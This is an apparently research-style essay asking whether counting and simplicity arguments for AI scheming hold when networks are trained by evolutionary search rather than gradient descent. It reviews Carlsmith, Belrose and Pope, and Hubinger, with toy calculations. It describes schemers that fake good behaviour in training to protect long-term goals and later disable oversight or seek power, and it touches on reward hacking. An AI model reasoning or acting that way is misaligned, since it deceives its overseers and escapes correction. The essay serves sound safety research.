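# Counting and simplicity arguments for scheming when training is evolutionary search

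## Scheming, learned goals and two ways of searching for weights

In AI safety research, a schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a means to a goal that extends beyond the training episode, usually because good behaviour now will gain the model, or other AI systems, more power later. Only a model capable enough to understand that it is in training, and to plan around that fact, can scheme. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines at length whether such models are likely to arise, assuming that developers train by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network's weights. Other methods search by random mutation and selection, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) applies one of them to language models of up to 32 billion parameters. Whether the arguments for expecting schemers carry over to these methods depends on how each method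 changes a network and on what it means for training to select a goal.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training runs the network on tasks, scores what it does, and changes the weights to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning, the score is called the reward. No step checks the model's goals or sets them directly. As Carlsmith points out, reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely but leaves open which internal objectives, if any, the model ends up with. Saying that training "selected" a goal therefore means that the search stopped at weights that produce behaviour the goal explains. By systems with goals, Carlsmith means systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and he grants that assuming such systems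 is a substantive assumption. Below, "wants" is shorthand for having goals in this sense.

Different goals can produce the same behavior. Carlsmith compares this to engineers who design good widgets. One wants to make good widgets, another wants a good performance review, and a third wants the review because it leads to a raise and a nicer house. As long as the reviews reflect the quality of the widgets, their work may look identical. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies the point to reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits faults in the scoring of a task. A model might do this because it wants reward itself, because it has learned a patchwork of habits that happened to be rewarded in training, or because it wants long-term power and needs to get through training first. All three models behave the same way in training, but in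 deployment the power-seeker might disable oversight or steer the training of later models, whereas the patchwork of habits is unlikely to produce competent strategies of a kind that training never rewarded.

### Four models that collect gold coins

Carlsmith sorts high-reward models into four classes. His running example is an AI that is rewarded for getting gold coins on the episode. The episode is roughly the period over which training puts pressure on the model, so training never penalises a model for ignoring what happens afterwards. This period may differ from what engineers call an episode, such as one game of chess. "Getting gold coins on the episode" is the specified goal, meaning what the reward process would still reward if circumstances changed but the process stayed the same.

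A *training saint* wants exactly what training rewards, which here is getting gold coins on this episode. A *misgeneralised non-training-gamer* has learned a related goal, such as getting gold things in general. Neither aims at the reward itself. If coins are the only gold things in the training environment, both collect the same coins and earn the same reward.

Reward-on-the-episode seekers and schemers do direct their efforts at the reward process. Carlsmith calls this training-gaming. Both also know that they are in training and what earns reward there, which he calls situational awareness. The *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants reward for its own sake and collects coins to get it. The *schemer* has a longer-term goal, such as filling the universe with as much hydrogen as possible, to use one of Carlsmith's deliberately silly examples. Collecting coins doesn't produce hydrogen, but if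 the model fails to collect them, training will change its weights and perhaps its goal. It therefore collects coins and waits for a time when nobody can retrain it. Carlsmith uses "schemer" only for models that seek power as a means to their later goal. A model that games its training so that the laboratory's staff get raises also has an ulterior motive, but he does not count it as a schemer.

Changing the environment can separate some of these classes. If gold cupcakes become much easier to get than gold coins, but only coins are still rewarded, the saint keeps collecting coins, while the lover of gold things goes for the cupcakes and its reward drops. The other two classes should keep collecting coins if they know that only coins are rewarded, so this test identifies only the lover of gold things. To identify the reward seeker, Carlsmith suggests making the model an honest offer, giving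 it either good evidence that dishonest or harmful conduct will earn reward on this episode or control over the machinery that assigns reward. A reward seeker has every reason to accept, but a schemer has a reason to refuse, since accepting would reveal what it is.

The boundaries between the four classes are somewhat blurry. Carlsmith doubts that one could always identify a single privileged specified goal, and he expects real models to mix these motives. Models in all four classes can earn high reward in training, which is the important fact for what follows.

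### Weights, functions and inductive bias

The weights affect the reward through the function that the network computes, which is its complete table of outputs for every possible input, including inputs that never came up in training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the link between weights and function the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. If Θ is the set of all possible weight settings and F is the set of functions that the network can express, the map sends each setting θ in Θ to the function f_θ in F that the network computes with those weights.

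The map from weights to functions is many-to-one. One of the networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs allow 128 input patterns, and hence 2 to the power 128 possible functions. That number is finite, while the weights vary continuously, so a vast number of weight settings must share a function. In any layered network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, can also change the weight settings without changing the output for any input.

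The step from functions to reward is also many-to-one. Functions that agree on the training inputs receive the same reward, even if they differ elsewhere. A model that pursues gold coins and one that pursues gold things in general are an example. Inductive bias determines which of the equally rewarded functions training produces. It is whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution to another that fits the training data equally well. Carlsmith treats it as a possible extra criterion on top of reward, and notes that a strong enough bias can even favour a model that fits the data slightly worse, much as scientists sometimes keep the simpler theory. He also mentions a phenomenon that looks like an effect of inductive bias. Some networks reach zero error on their training data while still doing badly on new data, then do well on new data after further training. The search moved from the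 earlier network to the later one even though both fit the training data equally well.

### Two weights and three searches

A network with two weights is enough to show how the search methods differ. Let every object have two features: g is 1 if the object is gold and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if it is a coin and 0 otherwise. The network gives the object a score of w₁ × g + w₂ × c and picks it up if the score exceeds 0.75. The training environment contains gold coins and no other objects, so the only score that ever matters there is w₁ + w₂. Training rewards the network for bringing that score close to 1:

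reward = 1 − (1 − w₁ − w₂)²

Reward depends on the network's score, not just on whether it picks the object up, so the search can detect small improvements in the weights. Reward reaches its maximum of 1 wherever the two weights add up to 1, and these settings form a line. At (1, 0) the network picks up anything gold, including cupcakes. At (0, 1) it picks up any coin, including silver ones. At both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) it picks up only gold coins, which is another example of two settings with the same function. A network this small has no goals in Carlsmith's sense and could not scheme. It can only illustrate the difference between a saint and its misgeneralised neighbours.

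*Gradient descent* calculates how steeply the reward would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that raises the reward. (Strictly, it lowers a loss, here the squared shortfall, which is equivalent.) If the search starts at weights (0.4, 0), the reward is 0.64 and the slope for both weights is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.12 to give (0.52, 0.12), where the reward is 0.87. Later steps get smaller as the slope flattens, and the weights approach (0.7, 0.3), a network that picks up gold coins only. Because the two weights always rise by the same amount, their difference never changes, so the starting point alone determines where on the line the search ends. If it starts at (0.8, 0), it ends near (0.9, 0.1), a network that takes cupcakes.

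A *genetic algorithm* searches for weights without calculating slopes. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a deliberately plain one. It keeps a population of N weight settings, scores each of them, and makes the top T parents. It then creates N − 1 members of the next generation, each by drawing a parent at random from those T and adding a little Gaussian noise to every weight. The last member is an unaltered copy of the best individual. This version has no crossover, the mixing of two parents' weights, which many genetic algorithms use.

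Take N = 4 and T = 2, with a first generation at (0.4, 0), (0.7, 0), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.1). Their rewards are 0.64, 0.91, 0.96 and 0.36, so the second and third become parents. With noise picked by hand to keep the sums short, the next generation might look like this:

| Origin | Weights | Reward | Picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6), copied unaltered | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.96 | gold coins only |
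| (0.7, 0) plus noise (0.2, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.99 | anything gold |
| (0.2, 0.6) plus noise (−0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.99 | any coin |
| (0.2, 0.6) plus noise (0.2, −0.1) | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.99 | gold coins only |

Three networks now share the top reward, and they compute three different functions. Only two can be parents. Because their rewards are equal, the selection depends on whatever breaks ties, such as luck in a noisy evaluation.

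The method scales much further than this. Such and colleagues evolved networks of over four million weights to play Atari games, using populations of about a thousand and runs of 348 to 1,834 generations. On 13 games, the genetic algorithm did roughly as well as the then-leading gradient-based methods and had the best score on three of them, though they caution that they had too few runs to establish differences on any single game.

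*Evolution strategies*, or ES, also tries out random changes but does something else with the results. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, brought the method to large networks. It holds one weight setting, makes many randomly perturbed copies, scores them all, and moves the one setting toward the perturbations that scored well:

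new weights = old weights + step size × average of (reward × perturbation)

Hayes and colleagues give this form, except that they first rescale the rewards within each batch. Salimans and colleagues also divide by the size of the perturbations. When that size is fixed, the division only rescales the step size.

Evolutionary search again starts at (0.4, 0). It makes four copies of the weights and adds a tenth of a different perturbation to each. The perturbations are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the copies are at (0.5, 0.1), (0.3, −0.1), (0.5, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.1), with rewards of 0.84, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.64. The search then multiplies each full-size perturbation by its copy's reward. The last two products cancel, and the first two add up to 0.48 for each weight, or 0.12 when averaged over all four. With a step size of 1, the weights move to (0.52, 0.12), the same point gradient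 descent reached.

The match is exact because the four perturbations balance perfectly, which random ones will not do. Salimans and colleagues used perturbations in opposite pairs to reduce noise, but a single pair of (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) would have moved the weights to (0.58, 0.09). That raises the sum, as it should, but it also raises the difference between the weights from 0.4 to 0.49, which has no effect on the reward. ES drifts by chance along the line of equal reward, while gradient descent on this problem never does.

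### A population and a centre point

Both evolutionary methods mutate and score networks, but they differ in what survives each step. After a generation of the genetic algorithm, there are four networks in the example, and they differ on cupcakes. A single lucky mutant can become the ancestor of the entire population. After an ES update there is one network, because the algorithm discards the perturbed copies. However well a copy scored, it leaves no descendants and only shifts the centre towards it.

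Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, compared the two methods on tasks that changed partway through, and they report that the genetic algorithm's population was far more spread out in weight space than that of ES. When a task changed, some member far from the rest might already solve the new one, and selection then let it take over. Unlike ES, which works by improving the average of its population, a genetic algorithm never tests its average. When the researchers averaged the weights of the genetic algorithm's population so that they could compare every method through a single network, the average could score well below the best member if the population was diverse.

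This affects what "the goal that training selected" could refer to. ES and gradient descent each produce one set of weights, but a genetic algorithm produces a population whose members may have different goals, so someone must choose which member to use. Such and colleagues chose the highest scorer. That is the natural choice, but it doesn't help when the top scorers differ only in what they would do outside training.

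### Genotype, phenotype and fitness

Biologists have studied mutation and selection for far longer than computer scientists have, and much of what they know about equally fit variants is relevant here. Their terms translate fairly directly. The genotype, an organism's inherited sequence, corresponds to the weights; the phenotype, the traits that sequence produces, corresponds to the function; and fitness corresponds to reward. Salimans et al. and Such et al. already use "genotype" for a weight vector and "fitness" for reward. The parameter-function map then corresponds to the map from genotype to phenotype, which is also many-to-one. For example, many RNA sequences fold into the same shape.

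The analogy with biological evolution is weakest for fitness. In biology, fitness means reproductive success, and reward affects that only through the algorithm's rules. In the first generation above, the networks with rewards of 0.96 and 0.91 had equal chances each time the algorithm drew a parent, and the better one's only advantage was its guaranteed copy. The network at 0.64 had no offspring, the same as the one at 0.36. In ES nothing reproduces, and reward is a weight in an average. Results from population genetics therefore apply more readily to genetic algorithms than to ES.

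In evolutionary terms, a saint and a schemer that both earn full reward are two phenotypes of equal fitness. The same is true of the network that takes cupcakes and the one that takes silver coins. According to Carlsmith's counting argument, schemers have an advantage in such a tie because so many different goals would lead a model to scheme. But an advantage in numbers can only affect the outcome through the search process. On the two-weight problem, the starting weights determined which solution gradient descent found, while the genetic algorithm's solution depended on which mutations happened to occur. What determines which of several equally high-scoring models training finds, and does the answer depend on the search method?

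## The counting and simplicity arguments, premise by premise

A counting argument for scheming compares the number of goals that would make a model a high-reward schemer with the number that would earn it high reward in some other way. Carlsmith calls one form of it the strict counting argument. Written out with an assumption that he identifies afterwards (premise 4), it runs as follows:

1. A model that does not scheme earns high reward only if it has one of a fairly narrow set of goals.
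2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, provided that behaving well in training really does serve such goals.
3. So there are more high-reward schemers than high-reward models of other kinds.
4. Training is about equally likely to produce any individual high-reward model.
5. So training probably produces a schemer.

In the gold coin example, the other three classes must all have goals close to gold coins or reward. A schemer could want hydrogen, or almost anything else that takes a long time to get. But the proviso in premise 2 matters, because the number of possible long-term goals is irrelevant if good behaviour doesn't serve them. The usual reason to think it does is what Carlsmith calls goal-guarding, where the model performs well to keep training from changing its goal. If goal-guarding doesn't work, some other benefit of scheming would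 have to replace it.

The word "more" is also imprecise. Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals is poorly defined and seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure of size rather than a literal count. He adds that a real computer can store only finitely many weight settings, so one could in principle count those instead. Counting weight settings may give a different answer from measuring the space of goals, and much of the later dispute is about which to use.

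Counting arguments can fail when outcomes aren't chosen at random. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but people build cars because they arrange the parts deliberately. The simplest argument for worrying about misaligned AI, that there are far more bad goals than good ones, has this problem. The strict counting argument partly avoids it by counting only models that already earn high reward, but it still needs a reason to think that nothing else about training favors some of those models over others.

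### Equal chances for every model

Carlsmith does not endorse the strict argument, because he doubts premise 4. One defence of the premise is that all high-reward models do equally well on everything training responds to, including its inductive biases. Selection would then be like picking a model uniformly at random, and would most likely produce a schemer. But schemers differ from saints in ways that might affect which of them training selects. Another defence is that training may favour some models, but since nobody knows which, each gets the same probability. Carlsmith objects that training might favour a whole class of models, in which case the number of models in each class would be much weaker evidence about which class training selects.

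Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. If every restaurant is equally likely, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 10/12, or 83%. If every cuisine is equally likely, it is 33%. Someone who doesn't know which cuisine Bob prefers has some reason to move towards the lower figure, though Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants still matters somewhat, since more restaurants mean more variation in quality. Giving each of his four classes of model an equal chance would put the probability of a schemer at 25%, regardless of how many goals lead to scheming. That figure is no more principled than one based on counting goals, because sorting models into just "schemers" and "others" would raise it to 50%.

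Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large ratio. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals (about a million trillion trillion) for each goal that isn't schemer-like, a number he made up. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, then 100 extra steps are enough to offset the ratio, which is not many for a large training run. Carlsmith mentions an informal estimate that training a model with over a trillion weights might take more than a million steps.

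However, the halvings only help if they remove schemers. If a schemer and a saint behave identically in training and earn the same reward, selecting for reward leaves their ratio unchanged, no matter how many steps training takes. The ratio falls only if scheming lowers reward or training has an inductive bias against scheming. Carlsmith does see a possible disadvantage to scheming, since a schemer has to do reasoning that other models don't, such as deciding whether to game its training. The 2¹⁰⁰ example therefore shows that training could overcome a large ratio, but gives no reason to expect that it will.

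Of the counting arguments, Carlsmith finds the one he calls the hazy counting argument most persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it. The number of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it does not translate into a probability. By contrast, a model could also game training in order to get the laboratory's staff a raise, but this depends on one peculiar goal, and Carlsmith would not give it significant weight just because nobody has ruled it out. He admits that the hazy argument is "unprincipled and informal", and he wonders whether it appeals to him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

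### Simpler goals

A count of goals does not depend on whether any of them is simple. The simplicity argument does, and it has premises of its own:

- Among models that earn high reward, training favours the simpler ones.
- Since schemers can have almost any long-term goal, some of them have very simple goals, while other high-reward models need more complex ones.
- The models are otherwise equally complex.
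- So training favours schemers.

The assumption that the models are otherwise equal comes from a 2022 analysis by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Hubinger treated a model's complexity as the sum of the complexity of its world model, its planning procedure, and its goal. In this analysis, only the goal differs between the classes. Carlsmith doubts that real models divide so neatly into these parts. A schemer has to reason about when to behave and when to defect, and that reasoning may take up weights.

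"Simple" can mean several things. Carlsmith uses *re-writing simplicity* to mean the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The length depends on the language, which theorists often ignore because switching languages adds at most a constant, but Carlsmith isn't sure the constant is negligible when the differences at issue may be small. He uses *parameter simplicity* to mean roughly how few of its own weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. He prefers this notion because weights are a resource actually available to training.

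Some people also use "simpler" to mean just "more probable to begin with". If any of a thousand townspeople might be the murderer, "a man did it" is simpler in this sense than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. If schemers are "simple" only because there are so many of them, the simplicity argument is the same as the counting argument.

Training might favour simple models because a simpler algorithm leaves more weights free for other work, which should raise reward. Carlsmith finds this explanation the most convincing, and under it simplicity matters only through its effect on reward. Training might instead prefer simple functions even when reward is equal, and Carlsmith cites some evidence that random weight settings tend to produce simple functions. The two explanations have quite different consequences when we consider how much simpler a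 schemer's goal could be.

### Fifty weights in a trillion

Carlsmith starts with a generous upper limit on how many weights a schemer's simpler goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it represents at least 10,000 such concepts. That leaves at most about a million weights per concept. If a schemer's goal needed only one weight, then leaving honesty out of its goal would save at most 999,999 weights, about a millionth of the network.

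Even this is too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. To pass as an honest model, it has to understand what its trainers want and how they reward it. All the models in the comparison therefore already contain the relevant concepts, and what matters is how much extra complexity it takes to turn one of those concepts into a goal. Hubinger sometimes describes this with a *pointer*. The goal contains a reference to where the concept sits in the world model, something like "pursue that", rather than a second copy of the concept.

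A pointer to a complex concept may not have to be longer than a pointer to a simple one. Carlsmith's example is pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese aesthetic of the imperfect and impermanent. Wabi-sabi may take more weights to represent, but once a model has both concepts, pursuing one need not take more weights than pursuing the other. Pointers could differ in length if the model stored its concepts in a numbered list, where earlier entries have shorter addresses. If the specified goal is number 12,634 and reward is number 35,364, any suitable long-term goal among the first hundred has a shorter address than either. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument, though he warns against taking the list too literally.

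The list also allows a rough estimate of the advantage. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so with efficient coding the average address is at most 50 bits long. If the simplest goal for a non-schemer has an average address, and each bit takes one weight, then a schemer needs at most 50 fewer weights. In a network of a trillion weights, that is one part in twenty billion. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky and doesn't try to work them out.

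If simplicity matters because it frees weights for other uses, 50 weights should make almost no difference to reward. But if training has a separate bias toward simplicity, strong enough that each additional bit halves a model's chances, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰. Carlsmith mentions a theoretical result of roughly this form, the Levin bound, in which the maximum probability that random weights compute a given function falls exponentially with the function's complexity. He was unsure how much content the result has. So his estimate makes the advantage look negligible only if simplicity works through reward. If the bias is separate, the size of the advantage depends on how strongly the search method favors short descriptions, which the estimate doesn't measure.

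The specified goal may not be complex. Training can reward things like collecting gold coins, which is much simpler than the goal people often assume, something like "act in accordance with human values". Hubinger and his co-authors have suggested that minimising error in predicting the next word is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is one reason Hubinger worries less about schemers in the first stage of training language models. Overall, Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have somewhat simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small.

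If training selects very hard for simple goals and the route it takes doesn't matter, it should also produce a schemer with one of the simplest possible long-term goals, whether or not that goal had anything to do with training. If maximising hydrogen were the simplest, a model trained only to collect gold coins would end up with that goal. This prediction is odd, and Carlsmith is sceptical of it. In the more usual accounts, schemers have goals that develop out of training, such as having gold things for all time.

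If concepts used often in training become simpler for the model to pursue, that would help saints and reward seekers too, because the specified goal and the reward are among the most heavily used concepts. Strong selection for simplicity also undermines the reason for scheming. If training will keep simplifying the model's goal after the model starts to behave well, good behaviour does not protect that goal. The simplicity argument therefore works only if the preference for simplicity is strong enough to favour schemers but too weak to change the goals they are trying to protect.

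### The same argument for overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) contains the best-known attack on these arguments, a parody that applies the same reasoning to overfitting. An overfitted network fits its training data but fails on new data. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while an overfitted one can give almost any answers outside the training set. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise. By the counting argument's reasoning, we should expect training to produce overfitted networks, but in practice networks usually generalise reasonably well.

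Their numerical example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers in an experiment by Caballero and colleagues. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power 100 million, which has more than 430 million digits. Training on 992 problems fixes only 992 of the answers. Among the functions that fit those 992 problems, the share that gets even half of the other answers right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the network generalised.

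Belrose and Pope reject the idea that training avoids the bad functions because networks can't represent them. They cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but got less than 53% of the test cases right, where guessing would give 50%. Many of them were close in weight space to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% right. So gradient descent does not usually end up at bad solutions, even though they exist nearby.

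Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one describes the outcomes. One standard example they cite is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Joining two random points on the circumference gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2, and picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. Premise 4 of the strict counting argument has the same gap, since "equally likely" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process that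 produces the models.

They extend the parody to the other two arguments. There are "lots of ways" to overfit, so by hazy reasoning we should also have given overfitting substantial weight. And a network that overfits could do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should favour such a network. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

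Carlsmith replied in the comments on the essay that it was reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before seeing the evidence. Suppose Bob's town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob played golf. That is little reason to ignore the number of Chinese restaurants when guessing where he ate. The success of neural networks counts against scheming only if it reveals a bias that also works against schemers. The obvious candidate is a bias towards simple functions, which may favour schemers instead. Carlsmith also rejects the simplicity version of the parody, because a function that fits the training data and then abruptly switches to a constant answer doesn't look simple.

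Carlsmith is right that the failure of one counting argument doesn't justify assigning scheming a probability of 0.1%. Belrose and Pope also offer evidence about inductive bias. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape. They make this argument only briefly, and Carlsmith regards evidence of this kind as more useful than further debate about indifference. The parody is more damaging to the strict argument, because it shows that we can't infer how training behaves from the number of functions alone.

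### Are goals the right things to count?

A defender of the counting argument could apply indifference to goals but not to behaviour. Belrose and Pope consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to restrict the principle of indifference to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. If a model had a separate slot for its goal, and the goal explained its behaviour, one might treat all goals as equally likely but not all behaviours, and the parody would no longer apply.

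Belrose and Pope deny that models are likely to work like this. They argue that training shapes a whole network for its tasks, and that keeping a general-purpose planner that could serve any goal takes a lot of resources. On their view, a goal is mainly a way of describing patterns in behaviour. They compare the opposing view to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at small black dots eat equally well wherever the dots are flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that frogs have no precise inner aim, only behaviour that works in the situations they are likely to meet.

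Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some behaviour, such as someone buying a ticket to New York because they want to go there. Belrose later clarified that the essay was not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. The problem remains even if we describe networks only by their behaviour. Two networks can act alike on every training input and differently once they have a real opportunity to seize power. We can ask which of these networks training will find without assuming that either has a goal slot.

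### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger, also in the discussion of the essay, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many different programs can compute the same function, and he argued that a counting argument should include all of them. He illustrated this with infinitely long strings of random bits, read as programs. Suppose a program that captures the pattern in the data needs n bits. The bits after it make no difference, so a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all strings begin with that program.

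Suppose a program that memorises the data has a core of 2n bits and uses another m bits to fix its answers to unseen inputs. There are 2ᵐ ways to choose those answers, and each complete program has a share of 2⁻⁽²ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾, so together they have a share of 2⁻²ⁿ, whatever the value of m. Having more possible wrong answers for new inputs divides this share among more programs but doesn't increase it. If the pattern is shorter to write down than the memorising core, programs that generalise have the larger share. Counted this way, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise.

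Hubinger applies the same method to schemers. Suppose an aligned goal takes 20 bits to specify, while giving the model some long-term goal takes 12 bits and specifying which one takes another 15. Any particular schemer then needs 27 bits and is 128 times less likely than the aligned model. But there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, such schemers, so together they are 256 times as likely. Schemers are collectively more likely whenever it takes fewer bits to require *some* long-term goal than to specify the aligned one. Hubinger also suspects that the simplest schemer, taken alone, may have a simpler goal than the aligned model. He therefore sees networks' tendency not to overfit as a reason to worry, because scheming may be the kind of simple strategy they learn.

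The calculation assumes that only one goal besides scheming earns high reward. Another commenter pointed out that many goals might be close enough to the intended one, and Hubinger agreed that the assumption was a simplification. Each such goal adds to the non-schemers' share. More importantly, the bit lengths are assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a real network.

Belrose replied that random bit strings are a poor model of neural networks. She argued that giving exponentially more weight to shorter programs is a substantive assumption rather than indifference, and saw no reason to think it carries over to gradient descent. She has also written that she would be "shocked" if networks' simplicity bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger said that he used bit strings mainly to expose the error in the parody and would be happy to count settings of a network's actual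 weights, but he conceded that researchers do not understand weight space well enough to do this effectively.

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, thinks this concession leaves the counting argument without support. He says the argument can't have rested on a count of weight settings if nobody can yet make one. A repaired version would have to estimate what share of weight space leads to scheming, allowing for the many settings that compute the same function. Hubinger's reply does save the general form of the argument, since a count over programs need not predict overfitting. But it doesn't establish that schemers take up more of a neural network's weight space than non-schemers, as the argument requires.

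Some of the disagreement arises because the writers are considering different models. TurnTrout argues against the idea that schemers will emerge from training on text followed by light fine-tuning on human feedback, and he sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's estimates concern goal-directed models trained on varied tasks with long horizons. One can reject the argument for lightly fine-tuned text models and still take it seriously for the models Carlsmith considers.

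### Restatements without a count

More recent work still observes that many goals fit the training data but does not count them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) points out that predictions of reward-seeking, of a patchwork of habits and of an almost arbitrary long-term goal have the same justification, which is that each motivation would lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. When the motivations lead to the same behaviour, something else must determine which one the AI ends up with. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an AI system might change its motivations by reflecting on them.

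*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats inductive bias as deciding which goal a model learns among those that fit the training rewards. One bias it mentions could favour long-term goals, because networks tend to learn robust, high-level concepts, and a goal defined by such concepts may extend naturally to longer periods. The paper rates the likelihood of this route to deceptive alignment, a close relative of scheming, as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and how people deploy it. The range is wide because the inductive biases are unknown.

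### Where the learning algorithm enters

The arguments combine claims about goals with claims about how training searches for weights. Replacing gradient descent with an evolutionary method can affect only the claims about search.

| Premise | Argument | Does it depend on the learning algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Far more goals lead to high reward through scheming than in other ways | Strict and hazy counting | No, once scheming pays |
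| Behaving well in training serves a schemer's long-term goal | All three | Yes, where the benefit is protecting the goal from change |
| Every individual high-reward model is about equally likely | Strict counting | Yes |
| There is no strong reason to think training avoids schemers | Hazy counting | Yes |
| Training favours simpler models | Simplicity | Yes |
| Schemers can have simpler goals | Simplicity | Not for re-writing simplicity; possibly for parameter simplicity |

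The last entry is less clear-cut because parameter simplicity depends on how a network stores its concepts and how easily it can turn them into goals. Two search methods might build networks that behave alike but store the same concepts differently, so the same goal could take more parameters to specify in one network than in the other.

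## Volume in weight space and whether the optimiser matters

To say how much of weight space leads to scheming, one needs a way to measure weight space. The usual method starts from a probability distribution over weight settings, which statisticians call the prior. It is normally the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights. The volume of a function f is the probability that weights drawn from the prior compute f:

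P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the prior density at the weights θ, and the bracket equals 1 if those weights compute f and 0 if they don't. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition to study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the common form of gradient descent that estimates each slope from a small random batch of the training data.

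Now suppose someone draws weights from the prior again and again and throws away every draw that doesn't fit the training data S. Among the draws that remain, f turns up with probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule for the case where a function either fits or doesn't, and P(f | S) is the posterior. Dividing by P(S) rescales all the fitting functions equally. If one of them had ten times the volume of another before training, it is ten times as likely afterwards.

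The same holds for classes of functions, so if training sampled from the posterior, the odds of a schemer would be the total volume of high-reward schemers divided by the total volume of all other high-reward models, though nobody has measured either volume. Sampling from the posterior would also give premise 4 of the strict counting argument the definite procedure it lacked, because "equally likely" would apply to weights drawn from the prior rather than to goals or functions.

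A setting of the two-weight network counts as fitting if its reward is at least 0.99, which means that its weights add up to between 0.9 and 1.1. Three functions fit: picking up only gold coins, anything gold, or any coin. Counting functions gives each a probability of one third. If the prior draws both weights uniformly between 0 and 1, the fitting settings form a diagonal band with an area of 0.19. Settings that pick up only gold coins cover an area of 0.10, and the other two functions cover 0.045 each, so weighting by volume gives a posterior of 53% for gold coins only and 24% for each of the others.

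These figures depend on the prior. If it draws weights between −2 and 2 instead, the band gets longer at both ends, where one weight is large and the other is small or negative. The share for "gold coins only" then falls to 17%, and the other two shares rise to 42% each. Real networks may be less sensitive to the prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several priors on their seven-input network, and the choice made very little difference to the spread of probabilities.

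### Strong and weak versions of the hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is the claim that training picks among well-fitting functions roughly in proportion to their volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) separates a strong version from weaker ones. In the strong version, training samples exactly from a posterior, so the probability density of ending at weights θ is proportional to p(θ) × exp(−L(θ)), where L is the training loss. The optimiser then only lowers the loss, and any preference among solutions with the same loss comes from the architecture, which gives some functions more of weight space than others.

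Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent with extra random noise at every step satisfies it in principle, but only if it runs for an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD doesn't satisfy it even in a simple bowl-shaped valley. SGD approaches the bottom much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, and its own noise doesn't correct for this because the noise is stronger in the steep directions.

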